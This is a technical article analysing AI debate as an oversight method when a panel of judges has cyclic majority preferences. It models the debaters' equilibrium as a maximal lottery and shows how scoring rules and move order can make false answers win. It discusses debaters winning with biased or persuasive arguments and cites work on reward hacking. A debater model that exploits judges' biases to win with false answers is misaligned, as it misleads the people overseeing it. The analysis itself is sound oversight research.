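# Maximal lotteries and the mixed equilibrium of AI debate when a majority of judges is cyclic

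## Debate, judge panels and majority cycles

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two systems each state an answer and argue for it, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, names the winner. Developers then train the systems to win. When a panel of judges decides by majority, its preferences can form a cycle in which most judges prefer answer A to answer B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Each answer then loses to some other answer, so a debater does best by picking among them at random, with well-chosen probabilities. Voting theorists have long studied such random choices, which they call maximal lotteries. How well debate rewards honesty depends on how much of that probability falls on the correct answer.

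### The debate game

The proposal comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. In its simplest form the game has five parts:

1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each agent states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. Each agent maximises its own chance of winning, so that one agent's gain is the other's loss.

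Nobody assigns the sides. An agent that knows the truth is free to state it, and Irving and colleagues count this among their reasons for optimism, since the rules do not oblige either agent to fool the judge. (Some researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then vote among themselves. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out, that is a different thing from arguing before a judge.)

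The debate serves mainly to train the agents. After training, users can stop at step 2 and take the answer. An agent that has learned to expect an equally strong opponent should open with an answer that survives attack, even if no attack follows. The method therefore depends heavily on which answers the agents learn to state. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds.

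"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first agent, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which puts him ahead because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge needs to hear only one line of attack and reply, not everything about Alaska and Bali, so a short debate can settle a question that involves many considerations.

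Alice should open with the best destination, because if she names any other, Bob can name a better one and win. This argument requires, as Irving and colleagues state, that the judge be able to rank pairs of destinations. That condition guarantees that one destination beats all the others in the judge's eyes. If the judge, having heard the strongest arguments, instead picks Bali over Alaska, Hawaii over Bali, and Alaska over Hawaii, then Bob has a winning reply to every opening.

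In the cycle of Alaska, Bali and Hawaii, nobody is ignorant about any comparison. Each has a clear verdict, but the verdicts don't form a consistent ranking. Irving and colleagues discuss a different problem, in which two places such as Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. They would then have the judge reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified.

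A single judge who gave those three verdicts would have made a mistake somewhere, and one could ask that judge to reconsider. That would not help with a panel, because its majority verdicts can form a cycle even when every member is consistent.

### From one judge to several

One reason to use a panel of judges is belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what they already think. The first remedy *AI safety via debate* lists is a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes pooling the judgements of several raters among its open questions.

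In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of claims about science and technology. Group votes by human judges were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it, or 65.3 per cent when each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence. AI judges gained much less. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them prompted to start from a false belief, went from 50.5 to 53.8 per cent, a rise that could be due to chance, and panels of seven did not do reliably better than panels of three.

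So a vote seems to help human judges but may not help AI judges. These experiments could not have produced a majority cycle, though, because each debate was between two statements, one true and one false, that the experimenters assigned to the debaters. With two answers and an odd number of judges who must choose, one answer always wins. A cycle needs at least three answers and debaters who are free to choose among them, as in the game Irving and colleagues first described.

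Researchers have also begun to use votes as a reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to attack the solutions. They queried a weaker judge model eight times on each exchange and rewarded each role according to its share of the votes. How votes are converted into reward affects what the debaters should do. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent when they trained without the critic, and it held up for longer. Here too the judge answered only a yes-or-no question, whether the solution was correct, and the eight votes came from one model rather than eight different judges.

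### Eleven judges and three answers

A question such as which of three bugs crashed a server has three possible answers. T is true, and F and G are false. A panel of eleven judges ranks the answers as follows.

| Judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | T | F | G |
| 3 | F | G | T |
| 2 | G | T | F |
| 1 | G | F | T |

These rankings record how each judge would rule on any two answers after hearing the best case that both debaters can make, rather than the judge's first impression. This simplification follows *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), which models debate mathematically. Once the two answers are chosen and both debaters argue as well as they can, the expected result is a fixed number. One can therefore leave out the arguing and study the choice of answers as a separate, small game.

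The judges in each row of the table prefer whichever of two answers is further to the left. T is to the left of F for the five judges in the first row and the two in the third, so T beats F by 7 votes to 4. The majority margin is the number of judges who prefer one answer minus the number who prefer the other.

| Pair | Votes | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| T beats F | 7 to 4 | 3 |
| F beats G | 8 to 3 | 5 |
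| G beats T | 6 to 5 | 1 |

Each judge ranks the answers, and a ranking is transitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains. A judge who ranks one answer above a second, and the second above a third, also ranks the first above the third. The majority preference is not transitive here, because majorities of the judges prefer T to F, F to G, and G to T.

The majority is a different set of judges in each comparison. Seven judges prefer T to F and eight prefer F to G, but only the five in the top row hold both preferences. Those five are also the only judges who prefer T to G, so most of the eleven judges do not prefer T to G.

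An answer that beats every other answer in a pairwise majority vote is a Condorcet winner. This panel has none and instead has a majority cycle, a set of answers in which each loses to another. If one of the two judges in the third row swapped G and T, T would beat G by 6 to 5 and would then beat every other answer. T also has the most first places, five against three each for F and G, so a vote for each judge's favourite would choose it. Debate doesn't count first places, because the judges compare only the two answers that the debaters put forward.

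If each judge were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three answers, independently of the others, about 8 per cent of eleven-judge panels would have a cycle. Cycles become more common with more answers, and with 25 judges and ten answers, nearly half of all panels would have no Condorcet winner. These figures are probably too high for debate, since judges who have read the same arguments will tend to agree, and agreement makes cycles rarer. But debaters do not choose their answers at random, and a debater that loses with the obvious answers can gain by finding an unexpected one that completes a cycle.

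### Why neither debater can settle on an answer

Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. The winner of a round gets +1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a tie. The payoffs always add up to zero, so it is a zero-sum game. A player who always plays the same move, such as rock, follows a pure strategy, while one who chooses at random with fixed probabilities follows a mixed strategy.

Every pure strategy in rock-paper-scissors loses to another. If a player always chooses rock, an opponent who notices will always choose paper. An opponent can also exploit uneven mixtures, though for a smaller average gain. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, a player who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4 per round. The only strategy that can't be exploited is to play each move with probability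 one third. It wins, loses and ties equally often against any opponent, so its average gain is 0.

When both players use that mixture, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Such a pair of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium, or a mixed equilibrium if the strategies are random. A zero-sum game may have more than one equilibrium, but Kovařík and Carey note that a given player's expected payoff is the same in all of them. This payoff is the value of the game, and it must be 0 if the game treats both players alike.

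In the debate, the votes of the eleven judges take the place of the rules of rock-paper-scissors. A debater who states T loses to one who states G by 6 votes to 5, G loses to F, and F loses to T. If the two debaters give different answers, the loser would do better with another answer. If they give the same answer, they tie, and either could win by switching to the answer that beats it. No pair of fixed answers is therefore an equilibrium, so any equilibrium has to be mixed. The probabilities of the three answers need not be one third each, because the three majorities differ in size and the reward may depend on their size.

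This analysis assumes that the debaters choose their answers simultaneously, as in Kovařík and Carey's model. If Alice had to speak first, as in the holiday example, Bob would win every debate before this panel by naming the answer that beats hers. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous moves as one remedy for this kind of advantage. Training may not lead two systems to the equilibrium, however. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that it might instead cycle, with agents becoming honest, forgetting how to expose lies, and then losing to liars.

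An honest debater who always states T before this panel will meet an opponent who always states G, and will lose every debate by a single vote. Only F beats G, and F is also false. If any one of the six judges who prefer G to T had preferred T instead, T would beat both other answers. Both debaters could then state T in every debate, and neither would have a reason to switch.

### What "true answer" means

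Calling T the true answer assumes that the question has one. UK AISI's agenda similarly assumes that the quality of an AI system's output is a fact that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it at the time. The question of which bug crashed the server has a true answer in this sense, so the judges who rank G above T are wrong, and better evidence or arguments might change their minds.

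Other questions have no single correct answer. Kovařík and Carey's examples of debatable questions include both solving a system of equations and choosing a restaurant for dinner, so they measure how far each answer deviates from the truth. For a question with a definite answer, the deviation can be 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one. For the restaurant, it could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. That works for one diner, but if eleven people with different tastes are choosing together, their majority can be cyclic even though none of them has made a mistake, and then no answer deserves the label T. The votes are the same as in a cycle over a question with a correct answer, so the debate game and its mixed equilibrium are also the same, but the result has to be interpreted differently.

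When a question has a true answer, Kovařík and Carey require optimal play in a debate to produce only answers with zero deviation. A mixed equilibrium that puts any weight on F or G, however small, fails that test, so the test does not distinguish a panel that nearly always gets the truth from one that seldom does. They also have a weaker standard based on the average deviation, which is the probability of a false answer when deviations are 0 or 1. A user who takes the trained system's opening answer without running the debate gets one random draw from its mixed strategy, so the probability of getting T is the weight that strategy puts on T.

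## Turning the panel's votes into a game

### From a long debate to a table of answers

The votes in the worked panel assume that both debaters argue as well as they can. To find the result of such an argument, say between T and G, one can work backwards from the last statement. The last speaker picks the statement that makes the judges most favourable to their side. The speaker before that picks the statement that gives their own side the best result after that reply, and so on back to the first statement. Repeating this for every pair of answers fills a table in which entry (a, b) is the result when the row debater defends a and the column debater defends b.

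Irving and colleagues did something close to this with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the picture, but the judge, an image classifier, did not. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. The researchers searched for the best moves separately for each of the nine false digits, and counted a win for the honest program only if the correct digit beat all nine. This happened on 88.9 per cent of the pictures, so the correct digit is a Condorcet winner for this judge on those pictures. When the lying program did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest program won on only 74.4 per cent. Having the debaters commit to an answer before they argue makes the table possible, and in this experiment it also made it harder for the lying program to win.

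The table records the judges' verdicts after the arguments, so a cycle in their first impressions matters only if it is still there after the arguments. In the holiday example, the judge's opinion changes with each new fact about passports, and only the final opinion belongs in the table. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every statement still changes that opinion at the end of the debate, debate is not working, and the table entry mostly reflects who spoke last.

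Judges' final votes can differ greatly from their first impressions. When Carro and colleagues polled individual human judges before and after a debate, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. But for the purposes of the table, arguing well only means arguing persuasively. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges explained their decisions in 196 debates in which one side used a biased argument, and sided with the biased debater 62 per cent of the time. A debater trained to win will use such arguments if they work, so the table has to include their effect.

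### What the table takes for granted

A table needs a fixed list of answers, but a language model that writes its own answers has no such list. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the set of possible responses is effectively unbounded, and that many of them differ only in wording. An exact copy does no harm in the debate game. If F appears twice, both copies get the same results against every other answer, so a debater can only split F's probability between them. A near copy, however, can change the outcome of a vote. G beats T by one vote, so a rewording of T that won over one of the six judges who prefer G would beat G. A new answer that beat T, F and G would end the cycle. Any result worked out from the table therefore holds only for the answers in it, and a new answer found in training would need its own row and column.

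The result for T against G should also be the same whichever debater defends T. Irving and colleagues achieve this by having one network play both sides, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. With two different models, an entry would depend on which model defended which side, partly because of the models' beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates among four language models on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, in which the models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. Two copies of one model share the same beliefs, so the table stays consistent, but its entries will probably lean towards whatever the model believes, whether or not it is true.

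The same experiments also support the game's assumption that a debater picks its answer to win. The researchers described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view, then let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge.

Unlike the debaters, who play to win, each judge should vote for the answer that seems better supported. A judge who cares only about the current verdict cannot gain by voting otherwise, because there are only two options. But a judge who cares which answer the trained system will eventually give may well gain. For example, suppose the three judges who rank F first, G second and T last vote for G against F. G then beats F by 6 to 5, and it already beats T by 6 to 5, so both debaters will state G every time. The three judges give up their favourite answer but never get the one they like least.

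Honest judges can also distort the votes if they confer first. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of three copies of one model discussed each debate before giving a final verdict. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1 per cent of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2 per cent. Such conformity will usually increase the margin without changing the winner, which is harmless unless the reward depends on the margin.

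### Two ways to score a vote

Under majority-verdict scoring, the debater whom more judges prefer gets +1 and the other gets −1. For the worked panel, the debater whose answer labels the row gets the following payoffs.

| | T | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **F** | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **G** | +1 | −1 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors. Under vote-share scoring, each debater's payoff is the majority margin instead.

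| | T | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| **F** | −3 | 0 | +5 |
| **G** | +1 | −5 | 0 |

The signs are the same in both tables because the votes are the same, but the incentives differ. If one debater states answer a with probability p(a), the other states b with probability q(b), and M(a, b) is the table entry, then the first debater's average payoff is the sum of p(a) × q(b) × M(a, b) over all pairs. Against an opponent who states each answer a third of the time, every answer averages 0 under majority-verdict scoring, so nobody can exploit that mixture. Under vote-share scoring, T averages (0 + 3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, F also averages 2/3, and G averages −4/3, so a debater who always states T beats the same mixture on average.

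Those three averages rank the answers by the Borda rule, which orders answers by their average support against the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard way of training a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, also ranks answers by this rule under ideal conditions. If such a model were trained on this panel's votes, with every pair compared equally often, it would give T and F the same score. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training. The model then ranks answers by the number of contests they win, and here all three answers tie with one win each. The debate game avoids these ties because it keeps the record of which answer beats which.

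Using eleven judges for every debate is expensive, and vote-share scoring does not require it. The developers can instead draw one of the eleven at random after the arguments and let that judge decide, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. T then beats F with probability 7/11 and loses with probability 4/11, so its average payoff is 3/11. In general, the average payoff is the majority margin divided by 11. Dividing every payoff by the same positive number does not change which strategy is best, so the incentives are the same as in the vote-share table. The draw has to come after the arguments because a debater who knew the judge beforehand could play to that judge's weaknesses. One judge's vote is also a noisier reward than the full panel's vote share, so training may need more debates.

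The payoff could equally be the chance of winning, 7/11 instead of 3/11. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, note that adding a constant to every payoff does not change the solutions of such a game. The original debate rules, in which each agent maximises its probability of winning, therefore fit either table. They give majority-verdict scoring if the whole panel decides each debate, and vote-share scoring if one randomly chosen member does. Kenton and colleagues' reward, a share of eight votes from a judge model, is vote-share scoring.

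The scoring rule affects how debaters argue as well as what they state. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater who expects to lose will gamble if only winning counts. Suppose a debater is heading for a 7 to 4 defeat and has a wild argument that would win two more judges a quarter of the time and otherwise lose the four already on its side. Under majority-verdict scoring, the gamble raises the average payoff from −1 to −1/2. Under vote-share scoring, it lowers the average from −3 to −8. If misleading claims are the usual form of gamble, this favours vote share. Because the rules encourage different arguments, the same judges might also vote differently under each. The worked panel assumes the votes are the same, so that any difference in the results comes from the scoring alone.

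Other scores are possible, including some designed to favour the better-supported side. Shi and colleagues worked out which scores preserve some basic guarantees when the payoff can be any function of the vote share. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only equilibrium answer when every losing share has a lower payoff than a tie and every winning share has at least the payoff of a tie. Both scores here satisfy that condition. If the payoff varies continuously with the vote share, a stricter condition confines all the probability to the top cycle, the smallest set of answers that all beat every answer outside it. This condition requires the payoffs for a win and the corresponding loss to average to the payoff for a tie, which margins also satisfy. For payoffs that jump at one half, as a majority verdict does, they prove that every equilibrium strategy is mixed when there is no Condorcet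 winner.

These guarantees would exclude a fourth answer that lost to T, F and G, but they don't favor T over F or G, because all three are in the worked panel's top cycle.

### Who answers first

With simultaneous answers, neither debater has an advantage, since the entry for (a, b) is always minus the entry for (b, a).

The order of the arguments can spoil this even when the answers are simultaneous. In the digit experiment, the honest program won on 90.4 per cent of pictures when it moved second and 87.4 per cent when it moved first. Carro and colleagues also found, in their 2025 experiments, that a judge model favoured the second of two debaters who spoke in turn. An effect of that size would hardly matter for F against G, where the vote is 8 to 3. But the vote for T against G is 5 to 6, so if speaking second gained T one judge, T would win whenever it spoke second. Developers can avoid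 the problem by having both sides write their arguments simultaneously, or by running each debate in both orders and comparing the results. Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous statements may make the game noisier or harder to learn.

The order of the answers matters much more. If the second debater hears the first answer before choosing, the opener loses every debate this panel judges. Every opening answer therefore scores −1 under majority-verdict scoring, and the opener has no reason to prefer the true answer to either false one.

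Under vote-share scoring, the openings are no longer equally bad. T loses to G by 1, F loses to T by 3, and G loses to F by 5. The opener's best choice is T, the answer whose worst defeat is smallest. The second debater then says G and wins by 6 votes to 5. The opener is choosing the answer a that maximises the minimum over b of M(a, b), and for T that minimum is −1. Voting theorists call this the minimax rule, or the Simpson-Kramer rule. It always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, since that answer has no defeats.

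The opener has learned to say T, but the judges have declared G the winner. A developer therefore gets the true answer by deploying the system in the opener's role and a false answer by relying on the verdict.

A change in one judge's ranking can also replace T as the opening answer. If one of the five judges in the first row ranked the answers F, G, T instead, T would beat F by only 6 to 5, and G would beat T by 7 to 4. T's worst defeat would then be by 3 votes, F's by 1 and G's by 5, so the opener would say F. With more answers, the minimax rule can even choose one that loses to every other. For example, if the three margins of the cycle on a larger panel were 3, 5 and 7, and a fourth answer lost to each of the three by 1, the opener would choose the fourth. Under simultaneous vote-share scoring, no debater would state that answer in equilibrium, because it lies outside the top cycle.

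Irving and colleagues suggest compensating whichever player is disadvantaged by the order of moves, as Go does by giving extra points to the player who moves second. In the worked panel with vote-share scoring, giving the opener one point would make the game even, and the opener would still say T. With majority-verdict scoring, extra points would not favor the truth, since they would raise the opener's score by the same amount for all three openings.

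In some debate protocols, one debater always goes first. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one AI answers the question and the other disputes whether the answer is correct. The protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium, the first AI answers almost all questions correctly. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), that protocol protects against lies because the second debater has a winning response to any dishonest strategy of the first, though the response may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. The worked panel meets a version of this condition, since F loses to T and G loses to F. But T loses as well, so an honest first debater can also be beaten. The 2026 paper's own protocol prevents this by making honesty a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the opponent does. No answer is dominant when debaters simply name rival answers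 before a cyclic panel.

### Training a leader and a follower

A game in which one player commits and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, trained language models to play one. Their models do not argue. A Leader writes a response to a prompt, a Follower reads it and writes another, and a preference model estimates what share of a group of raters would prefer each. This amounts to vote-share scoring with sequential answers. (The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) covers other leader-follower methods, but they can cast different parties in the two roles, such as a language model and its reward model.)

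In a standard Stackelberg game, the follower knows the leader's probabilities but not the leader's move, so the leader could play the mixed equilibrium of the simultaneous game and lose nothing on average. Pásztor and colleagues let the Follower see the actual response, which removes any benefit from randomising. They prove that the game always has a solution in which neither player randomises. For a three-answer cycle among three groups of raters, they show that the Leader picks the least exploitable answer, the minimax choice.

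Training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. If both players face such a penalty, and the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, Pásztor and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one solution, whatever the preferences. The Leader then randomises, choosing each answer with probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/τ), where r is the average vote share the answer gets against the Follower's reply, and τ is the strength of the penalty.

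In the worked panel, T gets 5/11 of the votes against its best reply, F gets 4/11 and G gets 3/11. If the reference model favours no answer and the Follower always finds the best reply, the formula gives a Leader that says T about 64 per cent of the time, F 26 per cent and G 10 per cent when τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.001, the value that worked best in the main experiment, the Leader would almost always say T.

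That experiment started from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Pásztor and colleagues built their preference model from five ratings of each response, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and treated the five as voters with equal weight. When they compared 20 responses to the same prompt, 57 per cent of prompts had at least one cycle. Comparing 20 responses gives many chances for a cycle, and these voters disagree by design, since one rewards brevity and another helpfulness. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often judges would be cyclic about a question of fact, but it does show that cycles occur in practice.

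The Follower's responses beat the Leader's 60.5 per cent of the time. That fits the advantage of answering second, although the Follower's responses might also be better simply because they are revisions. The Leader won 50.3 per cent of comparisons with a model trained for the simultaneous game. It could not have done much better, because no response beats an exact equilibrium strategy on average. With starting models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the Leader won only 37.7 and 36.2 per cent of these comparisons respectively, while the Follower won about half. Pásztor and colleagues think that different settings might narrow the gap at 1.5 billion parameters, and report that the 3-billion Leader was still improving when they stopped training.

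A larger test, with an 8-billion-parameter model, gives more reason to distrust the Follower's answer, which comes second. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares responses, the Follower had a length-corrected win rate of 44.6 per cent, against 35.0 for the Leader. But on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows its instructions, the Follower scored 61.9 per cent, against 71.7 for the Leader. The model they started from also did worse in the Follower's position before this training, and Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt is the cause.

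They think the Follower is mainly useful for letting a person ask again. If three equally large groups of raters form a cycle, and the user belongs to one of them, independent draws from the mixed equilibrium include the user's favourite answer 56 per cent of the time within two tries and 70 per cent within three. A Leader and Follower reach it 67 per cent of the time within two tries and always within three, because each new response beats the last and so moves one step around the cycle. This suits a user who wants a summary and can recognise a good one. But with the worked panel, the sequence would be T, G, F, and a user who doesn't know which bug crashed the server couldn't tell that the first answer was right.

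## Solving the game: maximal lotteries and the bipartisan set

### A lottery that no answer beats

Before the worked panel, every answer loses to some other answer. A debater can still avoid losing on average by mixing the answers in the right proportions. Suppose a debater states T, F and G with probabilities p(T), p(F) and p(G), and the opponent always states the same answer b. Under vote-share scoring, the debater's average payoff is

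p(T) × M(T, b) + p(F) × M(F, b) + p(G) × M(G, b).

This is the sum of column b of the margin table, with each entry multiplied by the probability of its row. If the sum is 0 or more for every answer b, then p is a maximal lottery. ("Lottery" is the voting theorists' word for any probability distribution over options.)

Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, described a maximal lottery as one that society likes at least as much as every other lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, require that p have an average margin of at least 0 against every lottery q. This is equivalent to checking p against every single answer. Against an opponent who mixes with probabilities q, the debater's payoff is an average of the column sums, and an average of numbers that are all at least 0 is itself at least 0.

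A Condorcet winner satisfies the definition without any mixing, since every entry in its row is positive except the one for itself. The table records only votes on pairs, so, as Brandl and colleagues note, individual voters need not have transitive preferences. The panel can include a judge model that prefers T to F, F to G and G to T.

### Why the debaters' equilibrium is a maximal lottery

A maximal lottery is defined by comparing a lottery with answers, while an equilibrium involves two debaters who each want to win. The two coincide because M(a, b) = −M(b, a) for every pair of answers in the table.

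1. If both debaters use the same probabilities, each averages 0. The pairing of a against b comes up as often as b against a, and the two payoffs cancel.
2. In any equilibrium, both debaters average 0. As *Nash equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out, a debater who averaged less could copy the opponent's probabilities and get 0. The value of the game is therefore 0.
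3. Suppose the debaters use p and q in an equilibrium. If some column had a negative sum under p, the debater using q could switch to that answer and average more than 0. In an equilibrium no such switch exists, so p is a maximal lottery. The same argument applies to q.
4. Now suppose that p and q are any two maximal lotteries, whether the same or different. Each debater averages at least 0 whatever the other does. The payoffs add up to zero, so both average exactly 0, and neither can gain by switching. The pair is an equilibrium.

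A maximal lottery is therefore the same thing as an equilibrium strategy. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so every panel has at least one maximal lottery, even when its majorities are cyclic. The four steps use only the symmetry of the table, so they also hold for majority-verdict scoring. The bipartisan set consists of the answers that have positive probability in the equilibrium under majority-verdict scoring.

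The same reasoning shows when debaters need not randomise. If a debater states a with certainty in an equilibrium, step 3 requires every entry in the row of a to be at least 0, so no answer beats a. Conversely, if no answer beats a, both debaters can state a every time and neither can gain by switching. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call a table in which every answer is beaten a generalised rock-paper-scissors matrix. If the number of judges is odd and each must choose, ties cannot occur, so a pure equilibrium exists only when there is a Condorcet winner.

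With only two answers, one of them always qualifies. Duersch and colleagues also prove that some answer qualifies whenever the answers can be ordered so that a debater's payoff against any fixed opposing answer rises to a single peak and then falls. Estimates of how long the server was down might have such an order, but T, F and G do not.

### The formula for a three-answer cycle

Let T beat F by x votes, F beat G by y, and G beat T by z. A maximal lottery must meet one condition for each answer the opponent might state.

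| Opponent states | Condition |
|---|---|
| T | z × p(G) − x × p(F) ≥ 0 |
| F | x × p(T) − y × p(G) ≥ 0 |
| G | y × p(F) − z × p(T) ≥ 0 |

Multiply the condition for T by y, the one for F by z and the one for G by x, then add all three. Everything on the left cancels, leaving 0. Three numbers that are each at least 0 can only add up to 0 if each of them is 0, so all three conditions hold with equality. Solving the equalities gives

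p(T) : p(F) : p(G) = y : z : x.

Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the worked panel, x is 3, y is 5 and z is 1, for a total of 9, so the debaters state T with probability 5/9, F with 1/9 and G with 3/9. The next table checks this by showing what each of a debater's answers contributes to the average payoff.

| Opponent states | From T | From F | From G | Total |
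|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | −3/9 | +3/9 | 0 |
| F | +15/9 | 0 | −15/9 | 0 |
| G | −5/9 | +5/9 | 0 | 0 |

T's probability of 5/9 comes from the vote between F and G, even though T isn't part of that vote. This is because a debater chooses probabilities that leave the opponent nothing to gain. Only G beats T, and an opponent who states G will sometimes face F and lose by 5. That loss is so large that the debater needs to state F only once for every five times they state T to remove any gain from stating G.

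Under majority-verdict scoring every margin counts as 1, and the same formula gives each answer a probability of 1/3. Each lottery can be beaten on average under the other scoring rule. When margins count, an opponent who always states T beats equal thirds on average. When only the verdict counts, an opponent who always states G gains an average of 4/9 against the mixture of 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9.

### Solving larger tables

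Debates with more than three answers have no such simple formula, but can be solved by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best value of a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The program for a debate has one unknown for each answer's probability and another, v, for the average payoff the debater can guarantee.

- Maximise v.
- For every answer b, the sum over a of p(a) × M(a, b) must be at least v.
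- The probabilities must be at least 0 and add up to 1.

Since the value of the game is 0, the solver should return v = 0 apart from rounding. Any other result points to a mistake in the table, such as an entry with the wrong sign. Ordinary software solves a table of 20 answers immediately. Filling in the table takes far longer, because 20 answers make 190 pairs and the judges must hear a debate on each. Leaving out any answer that all the judges rank below the same other answer reduces the work. Fishburn showed that such an answer never gets any probability.

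Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) already use this program to compare AI agents in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. They treat each test task as a voter that ranks the agents, then solve what they call the margin game. An agent that beats every other agent on most tasks gets all the probability, while agents that beat one another in a cycle share it. To rank the rest, they remove the winners and solve the game again. They published their code in OpenSpiel, a software library for games, and a developer could apply it to a table of debate results.

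A proposed lottery can be checked without trusting the solver, using only multiplication and addition. One computes the sum for each column, and if none is negative, the lottery is maximal. The column sums of the answers it uses must then be exactly 0, because none is negative and their weighted average is the lottery's average result against itself, which is 0. A small table can therefore be solved by hand. One guesses which answers the debaters use, sets those column sums to 0, solves for the probabilities, and checks that they are positive and that no other column sum is negative.

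Suppose, for example, that training turns up a fourth answer, H, which is also false. The six judges who prefer G to T all rank H directly above T. Of the five who put T first, two rank H second and three rank it third. H then beats T by 6 to 5, but loses to F by 7 to 4 and to G by 6 to 5. Against the old lottery, the column for H comes to

(5 × (−1) + 1 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 9 = 1/9.

A debater who states H loses on average, so the old lottery is still maximal and H gets no probability.

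If the judge in the last row of the original table, who ranks the answers G, F, H, T, swaps F and H, then F beats H by only 6 to 5. H's column becomes −1/9, so stating H is now profitable. T, F and H also form a cycle, in which T beats F by 3, F beats H by 1 and H beats T by 1. The three-answer formula gives T 1/5, F 1/5 and H 3/5. An opponent who states G beats T and H by 1 each and loses to F by 5, so G's column is (−1 + 5 − 3)/5 = 1/5. This is positive, so the new lottery is maximal.

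One judge's change of mind about two false answers has cut the probability of the true answer from 5/9 to 1/5. G's probability has fallen to zero, although G beats H. Under majority-verdict scoring, the probabilities stay at 1/3 each for T, F and G and zero for H, because the same answer still wins each pairwise comparison.

Equilibria usually involve few answers even when the table is large. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig in which maximal lotteries used fewer than four options on average, with up to 30 to choose from and several models of how voters form preferences. This seems to be because voters rank the options. Brandl (2016) showed in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that if coin tosses decided every majority instead of voters' rankings, each set with an odd number of answers would be equally likely to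 be the one the debaters use. With 30 answers, they would use 15 on average.

### Why an odd panel has only one solution

A prediction about what debaters will say is most useful if the game has only one equilibrium, as it does when the number of judges is odd. That equilibrium always uses an odd number of answers. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (Thananopavarn, 2024) gives an elementary proof, based on parity, for games scored by wins and losses.

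Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the solutions unchanged and makes a win count 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0. Let p be an equilibrium lottery and S the set of answers that break even against it. S includes every answer with positive probability under p. For each answer b in S, the new payoffs in column b, weighted by p, sum to 1, which gives as many equations as there are unknown probabilities.

In these equations, the coefficient for an answer paired with itself is 1, and all the others are 0 or 2. The equations have exactly one solution unless their determinant is 0. The determinant adds and subtracts products that each take one coefficient from every row and column. The product along the diagonal is 1, and all the others are even because they contain a 0 or a 2. The determinant is therefore odd, so it can't be 0, and the equations have exactly one solution.

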